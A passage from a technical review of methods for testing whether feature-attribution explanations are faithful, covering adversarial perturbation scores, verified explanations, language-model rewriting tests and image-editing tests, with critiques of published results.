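An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction. A flip at a distance of 1.3 proves that the minimum is at most 1.3, but a failed attack at 1.2 doesn't prove that the minimum is larger than 1.2, as Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*.

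A weak attack can distort a comparison if it works better on some feature sets than on others. Suppose the true minimum perturbation is 1.0 for method A's highlighted features and 1.2 for method B's. If the attack overshoots by 50% for A and 5% for B, it returns 1.50 and 1.26, so B wrongly looks better. Overshooting by the same percentage for both would leave the order unchanged. A failed attack makes an explanation look worse than it is when the attack perturbs the highlighted features, and better when it perturbs the rest.

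Some failures are easy to detect because adding features can't raise the true minimum. If the smallest change found gets larger as the highlighted set grows, the attack on the larger set missed a smaller change. The tester can correct this by carrying successful changes forward, since a flip found within the top 5% of features also counts for the top 10%. It also helps to run several attacks from different starting points and keep the smallest successful change for each set.

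Neural network verifiers provide lower bounds by proving that no change up to a certain size can flip the prediction. If a verifier rules out flips up to 0.8 and an attack finds one at 1.3, the true minimum lies between them. When the ranges for two explanations don't overlap, the tester knows which has the lower score on that input. Hsieh and colleagues did not use verifiers because they are slow and often give loose bounds on ordinary networks.

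### SHAP on ImageNet

Hsieh and colleagues averaged their results over 100 random examples from each of three datasets. They used a small image network for MNIST digits, a pre-trained network for ImageNet photographs, and a text classifier for Yahoo! Answers questions. For the text classifier, they scored the top five words. On MNIST and Yahoo! Answers, a random ranking came last on both scores. The ImageNet results were less orderly, and the table compares them with deletion and insertion tests that replaced pixels with random values.

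| Attribution method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Smallest change to highlighted features (lower is better) | Smallest change to the rest (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 143.27 | 28.06 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 256.51 | 109.94 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Plain gradient | 276.78 | 86.16 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Leave-one-out | 290.10 | 63.90 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
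| Random order | 314.82 | 31.73 | 56.11 | 17.98 |
| Greedy-AS | 219.52 | 183.66 | 43.97 | 31.62 |

SHAP had by far the best deletion score, so it would have ranked first in a paper that used only deletion. But flipping the prediction took a larger change to the pixels SHAP highlighted than to random pixels. SHAP also did slightly worse than random on insertion, and barely better than random on the smallest change to the other pixels needed to flip the prediction.

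The difference between 60.02 and 56.11 could be due to chance. It is small for a sample of 100 images, and the published significance tests don't compare SHAP with the random order.

Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's deletion score comes from adversarial artefacts, which are features that are vulnerable to perturbation but meaningless to people. This doesn't fit their Robustness-S result for SHAP very well, because that score should have been low if SHAP had picked pixels that were vulnerable to small changes. SHAP may instead have picked pixels that matter only when a much larger change overwrites them.

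They also argue that a set with good Robustness scores should do well on insertion and deletion, since an adversarial change is the worst case. This argument is sound for the features that aren't highlighted, but only up to the distance tested, and replacing a pixel usually moves it much further. The argument is weaker for the highlighted features, because a small, carefully chosen change can flip the prediction even when an arbitrary replacement would not.

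### A method that optimises its own test

Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues' own attribution method, had the best result on both scores in all three datasets. It builds the highlighted set in steps, each time adding the features that it estimates will most improve the score. It makes these estimates by trying features together with random sets of other features. Because Greedy-AS optimises the test directly, its better scores show that the optimisation works but not that its explanations are more faithful.

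Fel and colleagues add that Greedy-AS and the test use the same PGD attack. Greedy-AS therefore selects features on which this attack succeeds, and the methods might rank differently under another attack.

Greedy-AS's success on other tests doesn't seem to carry over reliably from one experiment to another. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, it was best in five of six insertion and deletion comparisons, and SHAP beat it only on ImageNet deletion. Fel and colleagues also replaced pixels with random values, but in their MNIST experiments Greedy-AS came last of nine methods on both tests. The two groups used different MNIST networks, which may partly explain the conflicting results.

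### Comparing scores across models

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that Robustness-S depends on how easy the model is to attack. They trained a good and a poor version of each model. On CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, the two versions had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. Robustness-S was much lower for the well-trained models, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

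As with AOPC, raw scores can't be compared between models, but this matters less when every attribution method explains the same model. In the linear example, doubling the margin doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. Averages can still mislead, because inputs with large margins count for more. In the linear case, dividing each score by the size of the smallest perturbation when all features can change would fix this. The first two features together would then score 1.02 and the third 5.10, whatever the margin.

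Kiourti and colleagues propose measuring instead whether an explanation stays similar for inputs that the model treats alike. This measure can't replace Robustness-S, because an explanation that never changes would get a perfect score even though it contains no information about the model. They also found that computing Robustness-S or Greedy-AS took hours unless they reduced the number of samples, and they could not run either on chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels. Most of the computing time probably goes to Greedy-AS, which can need more than 50,000 attacks per explanation, according to Fel and colleagues. Scoring a finished explanation at nine set sizes takes only nine attack searches for each of the two scores.

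### The same test on text

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, perturb their embeddings instead. They look for the smallest change to the embeddings of the top-ranked words that flips the prediction. They call this measure sensitivity and estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD) and a binary search. The table shows results for a recurrent neural network on Yelp reviews, averaged over three training runs.

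| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Smallest change to top-ranked words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.780 | 12.39 |
| LIME | 0.378 | 12.50 |
| VaPGD | 0.166 | 8.94 |
| Plain gradient | 0.139 | 9.44 |
| Random scores | 0.035 | 14.24 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first of nine attribution methods on comprehensiveness but second worst on the smallest change, while the plain gradient ranked last on comprehensiveness and second best on the smallest change. VaPGD, Yin and colleagues' own method, ranked first on the smallest change. It attacks the whole text and scores each word by how far its embedding moves. Like Greedy-AS, it has an advantage because it resembles the test.

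The rankings differ partly because the two tests treat opposing evidence differently. In a review that the model classifies as positive despite the word "hate", removing "hate" hardly affects the prediction. But making its embedding even more negative might flip the prediction, so an explanation has to rank "hate" highly to get a low score.

Small changes also disturb the rest of the input less. Yin and colleagues tested a parser, a model that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, on 100 sentences like "I saw a cat with a telescope", where "with" could attach to either "saw" or "cat". The parser's output stayed much closer to the original when they perturbed embeddings (a similarity of about 0.95) than when they removed words (about 0.8). However, a perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to a real word, so finding which rewording would flip the prediction requires a test that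 replaces whole words.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A change too faint for a person to notice can flip an image classifier's prediction. A search for the smallest change may therefore find pixels that affect the prediction through a quirk of the network and are unrelated to the object in the picture. An explanation that highlighted these pixels would score well but look like noise.

One could reply that a faithful explanation should highlight these pixels if the model uses them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that ordinary datasets contain patterns that are highly predictive but easily disturbed, and that networks learn them because they help on new data. It also argues that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on such patterns. If so, rejecting a score because the highlighted pixels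 look meaningless would confuse plausibility with faithfulness.

People may also be able to see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels computers had given to adversarial images. It also discusses whether such patterns are real features of the world or artefacts.

Hsieh and colleagues asked 30 people with a computer science background to mark the words most relevant to a text's category. The words Greedy-AS selected matched theirs best overall, with a mean average precision of 0.76 against 0.73 for the next-best method. This is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, but it shows that searching for small changes can select words that people find meaningful.

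The reply is convincing when a model relies on a strange pattern that is present in the input. But the attack can also add a pattern that wasn't there. If adding faint stripes changes the model's prediction from "horse" to "zebra", the pixels where the stripes go get a good score, even though the original prediction may have depended on the shape of the head. The absence of stripes is part of the reason the model didn't predict "zebra", so the score isn't wrong, but it doesn't measure what the model relied on to predict "horse".

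A small change can also produce an out-of-distribution input. An adversarial pattern may change every pixel by less than camera noise would and still be unlike anything in the training data.

### Explanations from verified bounds

Fel and colleagues use verification to produce explanations. Their method, EVA, computes guaranteed limits on the model's class scores over every possible change to the image up to a fixed radius. It uses these limits to bound how far another class could overtake the predicted one. It then repeats the calculation with one region of the image held fixed, and rates that region as more important the more the bound falls.

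On MNIST, EVA was about 260 times faster than Greedy-AS and had much better deletion and insertion scores. Greedy-AS scored slightly better on Robustness-S, at 0.061 against 0.069, but Fel and colleagues measured this with the PGD attack, so the comparison has no guarantees. Tighter bounds improved EVA's explanations. With the loosest of four verification techniques, its Robustness-S was 0.077 instead of 0.069, and its deletion score was 0.148 instead of 0.089.

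Fel and colleagues prove that EVA finds the best possible set for Robustness-S once the set is large enough to include every feature that the smallest adversarial change alters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the proof. The smallest L2 change usually alters nearly every feature, so the guarantee usually applies only to sets that contain nearly every feature. In the linear example, the change alters all three features, so the proof covers only the full set, for which every explanation gets the same score. The proof also assumes exact values where EVA uses bounds.

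The verification techniques were too slow for ImageNet, so Fel and colleagues estimated the limits inside the network from random samples and verified only the last part of the network, which loses the guarantee. Greedy-AS then had a clearer lead on Robustness-S, at 0.612 against 0.758.

### Fixing the radius and searching for the set

Much of the work since 2025 instead fixes the radius and looks for a small set of features to hold fixed, such that no change to the other features within that radius flips the prediction. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls this set a sufficient explanation, and *FAME* (2026) calls it an abductive explanation. Such a set passes a yes-or-no version of Hsieh and colleagues' second score, because any change to the other features that flips the prediction must be larger than the radius.

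The guarantee requires a lot of computation. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest such set is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, which researchers believe is harder than NP-hard. The search must choose among an enormous number of sets, and checking even one is a hard problem. Many methods instead find a set from which no feature can be dropped, although a smaller set may exist.

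Verifiers also time out before reaching an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes how the usual procedure treats a feature as important whenever the verifier can't reach an answer. In the paper's nine-feature example, the procedure returns features 6, 7 and 9, but the verifier found a flip only for feature 6 and timed out on the other two.

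They therefore report features with a confirmed flip separately from the unresolved ones. On an MNIST image, the usual explanation covered too much of it to be useful, while the pixels with confirmed flips showed a recognisable change from one digit to another. The network had about 230,000 ReLUs, switching units that make verification hard, whereas earlier methods struggled beyond tens of them. However, the network came from research on training models to be easier to verify, so the result may not hold for ordinary networks.

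Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, verify the highlighted features instead of the rest, and only against one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. Their method, ViTaX, ranks features by how strongly they affect the choice between the two classes. It then finds the largest group of top-ranked features that can all change by a set amount without switching the prediction to the dangerous class. In their 16-feature example, the guarantee holds for the top five features but fails when the sixth is added.

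A ViTaX explanation is meant to demonstrate resilience. It consists of features whose perturbation provably does not cause the chosen mistake. Robustness-S, the measure from Hsieh and colleagues, would penalise it for that resilience, because it gives better scores to features whose perturbation easily flips the prediction.

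## Counting the words a language model must rewrite to flip a prediction

A tester can look for a flip in real text, rather than in word embeddings, by masking the words an explanation highlights and having a second language model, the editor, write new ones until the tested model changes its answer. The explanation's score is the share of words masked by that point, with lower being better. The main difficulty is that the editor can flip the prediction by adding new evidence, even if the explanation missed the words that mattered.

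### MiCE and Polyjuice

The test grew out of methods that use rewritten texts as explanations. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) looks for a small, fluent edit that changes a prediction to a chosen alternative. MiCE masks the tokens with the largest gradients and gives the editor the masked text and the target label. A binary search tries four masking levels between 0 and 55%, with 15 rewrites at each. If no rewrite produces the target label, MiCE runs up to two more rounds, starting from the most promising rewrites.

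On IMDB film reviews, MiCE flipped every prediction, with an average edit distance equal to 17.3% of the original word count. It made the prediction for one review negative by changing the closing rating from 7/10 to 4/10, while leaving nearly all the praise alone. The classifier had learned to rely heavily on ratings.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built Polyjuice by training the language model GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to produce many kinds of natural rewrite, such as negations and single-word swaps. Polyjuice generates these rewrites without a target label, and they can be used to find cases where importance scores mislead. In one example, a classifier judged "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" to be a duplicate of a similar question. SHAP gave "friend" a low score, yet changing it to "woman" flipped the prediction. SHAP gave "in depression" a high score, but changing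 it to "suicidal" did not change the prediction. SHAP estimates importance by masking words, and masking a word can affect a prediction differently from replacing it with another word.

### The steps of the protocol

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh turned this kind of editing into a test of attribution methods:

1. The tested model classifies a text. The tester notes the predicted label and the runner-up, the label with the second-highest score.
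2. An attribution method scores each token for its effect on the choice between these two labels.
3. The tester masks the top-ranked 10% of tokens.
4. The editor receives the masked text and the runner-up label, and writes a complete new version.
5. The tested model classifies the new version. If the prediction hasn't flipped, the tester masks 20% of the original tokens and tries again, then 30%, 40% and 50%.

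The score is the share masked at the first flip, and texts that never flip count as 50%.

The scores in step 2 are contrastive:

contrastive score = score for the predicted label − score for the runner-up

If "amazingly" scores 0.5 for "positive" and −0.3 for "negative", its contrastive score is the difference, 0.8. A word that scores 0.2 for both gets 0 because it favours neither label. Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of thousands, so asking why a model chose "positive" over "negative" is more informative than asking why it chose "positive" over everything else.

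In an invented run on the cop-story review, the runner-up is "negative" and the attribution method ranks "amazingly" first and "well" second.

| Share masked | What the editor receives | What the editor writes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A cop story that understands the medium ___ well | A cop story that understands the medium fairly well | Positive |
| 20% | A cop story that understands the medium ___ ___ | A cop story that understands the medium very poorly | Negative |

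The score for this review is 20%.

### How the editor learns

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh train the editor on labelled texts, so it doesn't need examples of rewritten ones. They mask a random 5 to 50% of the tokens in each text, add the true label, and train the editor to write out the original. For example, it might receive "a clear ___ of ___" with the label "positive" and have to produce "a clear sense of purpose". They make eight passes through the data, with different masks each time.

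The label helps the editor predict the missing words, so the editor learns which words go with which label. In the test, the editor receives the runner-up label instead of the true one and fills the gaps with words that fit the runner-up.

In this format, the editor writes out the whole text, so it can change words that were never masked. It has learned to copy those words, but nothing forces it to. MiCE's editor generates only the missing passages, so the rest of the text can't change within a round.

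### Results on Gemma-2b

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned one version for each dataset and used the other, which was already tuned to follow general instructions, unchanged. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole reviews) and AG-News (news articles on four topics). The editors were Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B (the numbers are parameters in billions). The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked when Pythia-1.4B was the editor (lower is better).

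| Attribution method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
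| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

Gradient norm uses the size of the gradient but not its direction. Erasure is another name for leave-one-out. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that fits a linear model.

For the fine-tuned model, gradient norm and erasure were clearly better than random on SST-2 and IMDB with all three editors. The flip rates show the same pattern. With Pythia-1.4B on SST-2, gradient norm flipped 67.5% of predictions, a random order 22.5% and Integrated Gradients 18.5%. On AG-News, erasure did best but flipped only 24.5%, compared with 18.5% for a random order. Turning a sports report into a business report probably takes more new words than turning praise into criticism.

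Integrated Gradients did no better than random on SST-2. It also did poorly when Yin and colleagues looked for the smallest change to word embeddings, and the results may be similar because both tests favour words that could have a large effect if changed. The settings may also have contributed, since Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated the path from the blank input to the real one coarsely, with only five steps.

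The leads over random were much smaller for the instruction-tuned model. On AG-News, a random order did best with both Pythia editors. With GPT-J, KernelSHAP appears to beat the random order (37.2% against 39.2%), but the averages in that column contradict the published flip rates. The random order flipped 17% of predictions with GPT-J, and the other 83% of texts each count as 50%. Even if every flip had come at the first step, at 10%, the average would be 0.83 × 50 + 0.17 × 10 = 43.2%, well above 39.2%. KernelSHAP's lead is therefore not good evidence that any method works on this dataset.

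The choice of editor also affects which method looks best. On IMDB with the instruction-tuned model, using Pythia-1.4B as the editor, gradient norm flipped 37.5% of predictions and a random order flipped 30.0%. With GPT-J as the editor, gradient norm flipped 44.0% and the random order flipped 55.5%.

### Do the rewritten texts look natural to the tested model?

Using an editor is meant to avoid out-of-distribution inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked this by having the tested model calculate how improbable each text was. They counted an altered text as out of distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned model. Each range covers six sets of attribution scores, including two versions of gradient norm, and each figure is an average over masking levels from 10 to 50%.

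| What replaces the tokens | Out of distribution, SST-2 | Out of distribution, AG-News |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an editor | 0.7–10.9% | 4.5–7.8% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 19.9–83.8% | 11.5–74.9% |
| Nothing, but the model can't attend to the tokens | 62.6–80.9% | 50.8–79.1% |
| Mask tokens | 93.3–99.5% | 85.7–98.2% |
| Unknown-word tokens | 97.3–100% | 98.0–99.9% |

The wide range for deletion is a problem for ordinary removal tests because they compare attribution methods on texts of very different quality, even when each method removes the same number of words. On SST-2, deleting the words that gradient norm ranked highest put 19.9% of texts out of distribution, while deleting the same share of words chosen by KernelSHAP put 81.4% out of distribution. Editors nearly remove this difference, which is the best argument for using them.

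For the fine-tuned model, hardly any text crossed the threshold, whatever replaced the tokens. On SST-2, at most 3.4% of texts did. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to corrupted input. But they also cite research showing that fine-tuning removes the general knowledge of language needed to recognise unusual text. The low figures may therefore mean that the detector had stopped working.

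The check also misses text that is unusually predictable, such as a phrase repeated several times, because it flags only improbable text.

### How far the rankings agree

For each SST-2 text and each kind of replacement, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods by how much masking each needed to flip the prediction. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings.

| Rankings compared | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
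|---|---|---|
| One editor and another | 0.76–0.79 | 0.74–0.76 |
| An editor and mask tokens | 0.80–0.83 | 0.48–0.51 |
| An editor and unknown-word tokens | 0.79–0.83 | 0.56–0.57 |
| An editor and deletion | 0.75–0.78 | 0.54–0.56 |
| An editor and blocked attention | 0.74–0.79 | 0.55–0.57 |

For the fine-tuned model, the editors' rankings agreed with the mask-token ranking at least as well as with each other, so mask tokens would have given a similar ranking with much less computation. For the instruction-tuned model, the editors' rankings agreed well only with each other. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think the other replacements gave different rankings because they produced out-of-distribution text, which is consistent with the naturalness check.

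Agreement between editors is weaker evidence that their rankings are right. All three were trained on the same datasets in the same way and were given the target label, so they could share a bias. Ties also make the correlations hard to interpret. On each text, a method can get only one of five scores, from 10 to 50%, so at least two of the six attribution methods must tie. If the calculation puts tied methods in a fixed order, for example, the rankings will seem to agree more than they do.

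### Evidence that the editor writes

Suppose an attribution method wrongly ranks "story" first in the cop-story review. Deleting "story" would probably leave the prediction positive. But an editor with the target label "negative" could change the review to "A cop disaster that understands the medium amazingly well". If the prediction flips, the method gets the best possible score of 10%, even though the model never relied on "story".

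Ross and colleagues measured how much the target label helps MiCE's editor. They varied whether the editor received labels during training and during editing, and kept the IMDB classifier and the attribution method the same.

| Label given in training | Label given when editing | Flip rate | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 99.4% | 0.369 |
| No | Yes | 99.7% | 0.362 |
| Yes | No | 99.9% | 0.327 |
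| Yes | Yes | 100% | 0.173 |

MiCE needed edits less than half as large when its editor was trained with labels and given one for each edit, compared with an editor that had no labels. The explanation had not improved, so the whole difference came from the editor. The flip rates barely changed because MiCE tries so many rewrites that one nearly always flips the prediction.

Inserting new text can be a problem for some purposes, but it helps when looking for bugs in a model. Ross and colleagues trained a question-answering model on data in which the phrase "It is interesting to note that" sometimes appeared just before the correct answer. The model's test accuracy was 84%, the same as a normal model's, so accuracy didn't reveal the flaw. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the words "interesting to note that". Highlighting could not have revealed this reliance in texts that lacked the phrase.

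The same insertion confounds a test of an attribution method. The inserted phrase wasn't in the original text, so it can't have contributed to the original prediction, yet an editor could flip that prediction by inserting the phrase at almost any masked position. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh concede that their editor may pick up the tested model's shortcuts. This seems especially likely for the fine-tuned model, because it and the editor were trained on the same datasets.

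A simple control would be to rerun the test with the editor targeting the original label. Flips in that run would show how often rewriting alone disturbs the prediction. The difference between the two runs would show how much targeting the runner-up label helps flip the prediction, although it wouldn't separate the effect of adding new evidence from that of removing old evidence.

### More masking also means more attempts

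A text that flips at 50% masking has had five rewrites, compared with one for a text that flips at 10%. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of flipping the prediction, however many words are masked. After five rewrites, 41% of predictions will have flipped, and the average score will be about 41%. That is close to many published averages, although masking more words has no effect in this example.

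Every method gets the same maximum number of attempts, so this doesn't obviously favour one over another. But it means an average of 41% doesn't show that the editor needed to rewrite 41% of the words. A tester could separate the two effects by making five rewrites at every masking level.

### Masked words and changed words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's score measures the share of tokens masked, although they describe it as the share the editor has to change. The two differ if the editor puts some of the original words back. If the tester masks three words of the cop-story review and the editor restores two of them, the share masked is 33% and the share changed is 11%. The editor may also change words outside the masks, which the score doesn't count. Reporting the edit distance between the original and the rewritten text, as Ross and colleagues do for MiCE, would cover both cases, though like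 any word count it wouldn't measure how much the meaning changed.

More than one small edit may flip the same prediction. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those of people who had rewritten 76 IMDB reviews. The edits were similar in size, with MiCE changing 17.9% of the words and people changing 14.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the particular words that people changed. An explanation can therefore miss the words in one successful edit and still mark words that would flip the prediction if changed.

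### What a random ranking controls

Masking tokens in random order uses the same masking levels, editor, target label and maximum number of attempts as masking them by gradient norm. Apart from sampling error, the gap between 33.5% for gradient norm and 44.6% for random order must therefore come from which tokens were masked, so the editor alone does not determine edit size.

Some positions give an editor more ways to flip the prediction than others, so a smaller edit doesn't show that the model relied on the replaced words. Replacing "the" in "understands the medium" offers few ways to express a negative opinion, while replacing a noun or an adjective offers many.

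Suppose a ten-word review has five content words and five function words such as "the" and "of". The model relies on only one of the content words, but the editor can flip the prediction by rewriting any of the five. An attribution method that ranks the content words first, in any order, needs to mask only 10% of the words to flip the prediction. A random order needs about 18% on average, because it often masks function words first. The method therefore beats random by a wide margin without using any information about the model.

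Matching the random words by part of speech would remove some of this advantage. Another baseline could rank content words first, in random order. If gradient norm also beats that baseline, its advantage comes from more than favoring content words.

### Editors that don't aim for a flip

An editor can choose words to produce the other label only if it is given that label. *SCENE* (Zheng and Pamuksuz, 2024) replaces the top-ranked tokens with words that a BERT model rates as likely in context, and it doesn't require the prediction to flip. Its first score is the average drop in the probability of the original prediction. Its second divides the drop by the embedding distance between the original and edited texts.

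Without a target, the replacement may not test much. If the tester masks "love" in "I love this movie", a good gap-filler may well put "love" back, leaving the probability unchanged. The second score also handles negation poorly, as embedding distance does, because an edit that reverses the meaning but barely changes the embedding will look like a tiny edit with a large effect.

A label-free editor can also be biased. Wu and colleagues noticed that Polyjuice was slightly more likely to write negative words than positive ones in some contexts, which would make positive reviews easier to flip.

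In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test the explanations that language models write in words, which usually refer to concepts such as a person's age. For each concept in a question, they have a second language model change the concept's value or remove the information, and leave everything else alone. They measure the concept's true effect by how much the tested model's answers change. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this effect and how often the model's explanations cite the concept as an influence.

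In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders, so the woman now had the age and skills first given to the man. GPT-3.5 still chose the woman 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender. The editor was not given a target answer, so the result is much harder to attribute to added evidence. The method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, which is easier to satisfy for a candidate's gender than for two related symptoms in a medical case.

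### Larger and newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's protocol on a larger or newer model. They list as limitations the resources needed to generate text, especially long text, and the need for a strong editor. They tested only classification, so it isn't known how the protocol would work for translation or open-ended answers.

The closest experiment with larger editors is in *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025). *FitCF* finds the words most important to a BERT classifier and includes them in a prompt asking a larger language model to rewrite the text. The larger model also judges whether the label has changed, so the attribution explains one model and the flip happens in another. The results are therefore unsuitable for testing faithfulness, but they show how much the results depend on the editor.

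The choice of language model affected the flip rate far more than the choice of attribution method. On AG-News, with the simpler of two prompting methods, Llama3-8B flipped 93.5 to 98.0% of labels, depending on which of four attribution methods selected the words. Qwen2.5-72B, nine times the size, flipped only 16.7 to 25.0%. The models also changed much more than the highlighted words. In one setting with Qwen2.5-32B, the average edit distance was 2.10 times the length of the original text.

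Other recent work on attribution for language models still removes or overwrites text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models with measures that include deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests models including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B by overwriting whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops. Its method won all 40 comparisons on two of the datasets. A naturalness check would make that result more convincing, because placeholder tokens were unnatural inputs for the instruction-tuned Gemma.

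### Editing images

Image editors now make a similar test possible for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) ask a model a question about an image and have it explain its answer. A language model picks out the visual feature cited in the explanation and writes an instruction to change it. An image editor makes the change, and the vision-language model answers the same question about the new image.

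A language model judge gives one point if the new answer fits the intended change and one if the new explanation acknowledges it. The two scores are multiplied, so an explanation passes only if it earns both points. On 120 examples, the average score ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Gemini scored 0.674 and the second-best model, Qwen 2.5 VL-7B, scored 0.559, a lead of 0.115. But Gemini's score fell to 0.555 when Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and instruction writer. Switching the image editor changed the score by only 0.02 to 0.03. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that scores vary with the judge, but they didn't publish the other models' scores with the Qwen judge, so the size of Gemini's lead is uncertain.

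The score also conflates faithfulness with visual perception. If the question depends on the colour of a light and the image editor changes it from yellow to green, a model that detects and mentions the new colour gets full marks, even if its first explanation was a rationalisation. The judge reads the editing instruction but doesn't see the edited image, so if the editor fails to make the change, a model that correctly describes the image loses points.

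Ding and colleagues don't measure edit size or compare with random edits, though they suggest adding a measure of visual similarity. Their edits can also add new evidence, a problem that also complicates the text protocol. They prompt for a change that will alter the original answer or explanation. In one of their examples, a model has identified a man as a doctor by his white coat and stethoscope. The instruction to the image editor is to replace the stethoscope with large red headphones and to avoid medical equipment, hospitals and clinics. If the answer then changes, the cause could be the missing stethoscope, the new headphones or the loss of every other medical clue.

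## Balancing small edits against flips that tell us something

Edits in a perturbation test can be too small as well as too large. Masking one word of a long review rarely changes the prediction, whichever word it is, so most inputs don't help the tester compare explanations. Masking most of the review changes nearly every prediction, so good and bad explanations get about the same score.

### Where the gap is widest

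These invented results compare attributed edits, which alter the top-ranked words, with matched random edits. The last column gives roughly how many inputs the tester would need for the gap to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. This figure applies when each kind of edit has its own set of inputs.

| Words edited | Attributed edits that flip | Random edits that flip | Gap | Inputs needed |
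|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2% | 3 points | 300 |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 37 |
| 20% | 55% | 15% | 40 points | 10 |
| 40% | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 24 |
| 60% | 97% | 95% | 2 points | 770 |

The gap is largest at an edit size of 20%. A tester with 100 inputs would probably get a clear result at 10, 20 or 40%, but not at 5 or 60%. The flip rate for attributed edits doesn't show this on its own, because it is highest at 60%, where the gap is only 2 points.

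The ratio of the two flip rates peaks at a different edit size, 10%, where attributed edits flip 4 times as many predictions as random ones, compared with 3.7 times as many at 20%. But the ratio is unstable when random edits flip few predictions. With 100 inputs, random edits would flip about five predictions at 10%. Two more flips would lower the ratio to 2.9, and two fewer would raise it to 6.7.

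Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, show that redacting one word often fails to flip a prediction. They had Tulu-2 7B, a small open language model, label short messages as positive or negative. They then redacted each word in turn to find the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Redacting that word flipped the prediction for only 34% of 1,000 messages. With two labels, almost no other choice of a single word could have flipped more, so even an ideal explanation would have left about two thirds of the predictions unchanged. When the model itself named the most important word, redacting it flipped 12%.

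### Choosing the budget on separate data

The tester shouldn't choose the budget using the data they will report. Each gap in the table is an estimate, and the widest of five is probably wide partly by luck, so reporting it exaggerates the method's success. Which method wins can also depend on the budget, as it did for GPT-2's gradient and attention weights on German text, so a tester who chose the budget after seeing those results could have favoured either.

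A fairer procedure for 500 inputs would be:

1. Set aside 100 inputs for choosing the budget, and leave them out of the final results.
2. On those 100, measure the flip rates of every method and of matched random edits at several sizes.
3. Average the gap over all the methods, and choose the size at which this average is widest.
4. Run every method at that size on the other 400 inputs.

Averaging prevents any one method from setting the budget, but if three of the four methods are closely related, the budget will suit them. A stricter rule is to use only the random edits and set the budget at the largest size where they flip no more than, say, 20% of predictions. In the table this also gives a budget of 20%, since random edits flip 15% of predictions at that size and 60% at the next. Because the rule doesn't use the attributed edits, no attribution method can influence the choice, but those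 edits could flip very few predictions at the chosen size.

An edit size that suits one dataset may not suit another. Editors had to rewrite more of a news article to change its topic than of a film review to reverse its sentiment. The tester should therefore choose an edit size for each combination of model and dataset, use it for every method, and also publish the results at the other sizes.

### Weighing distance against the target

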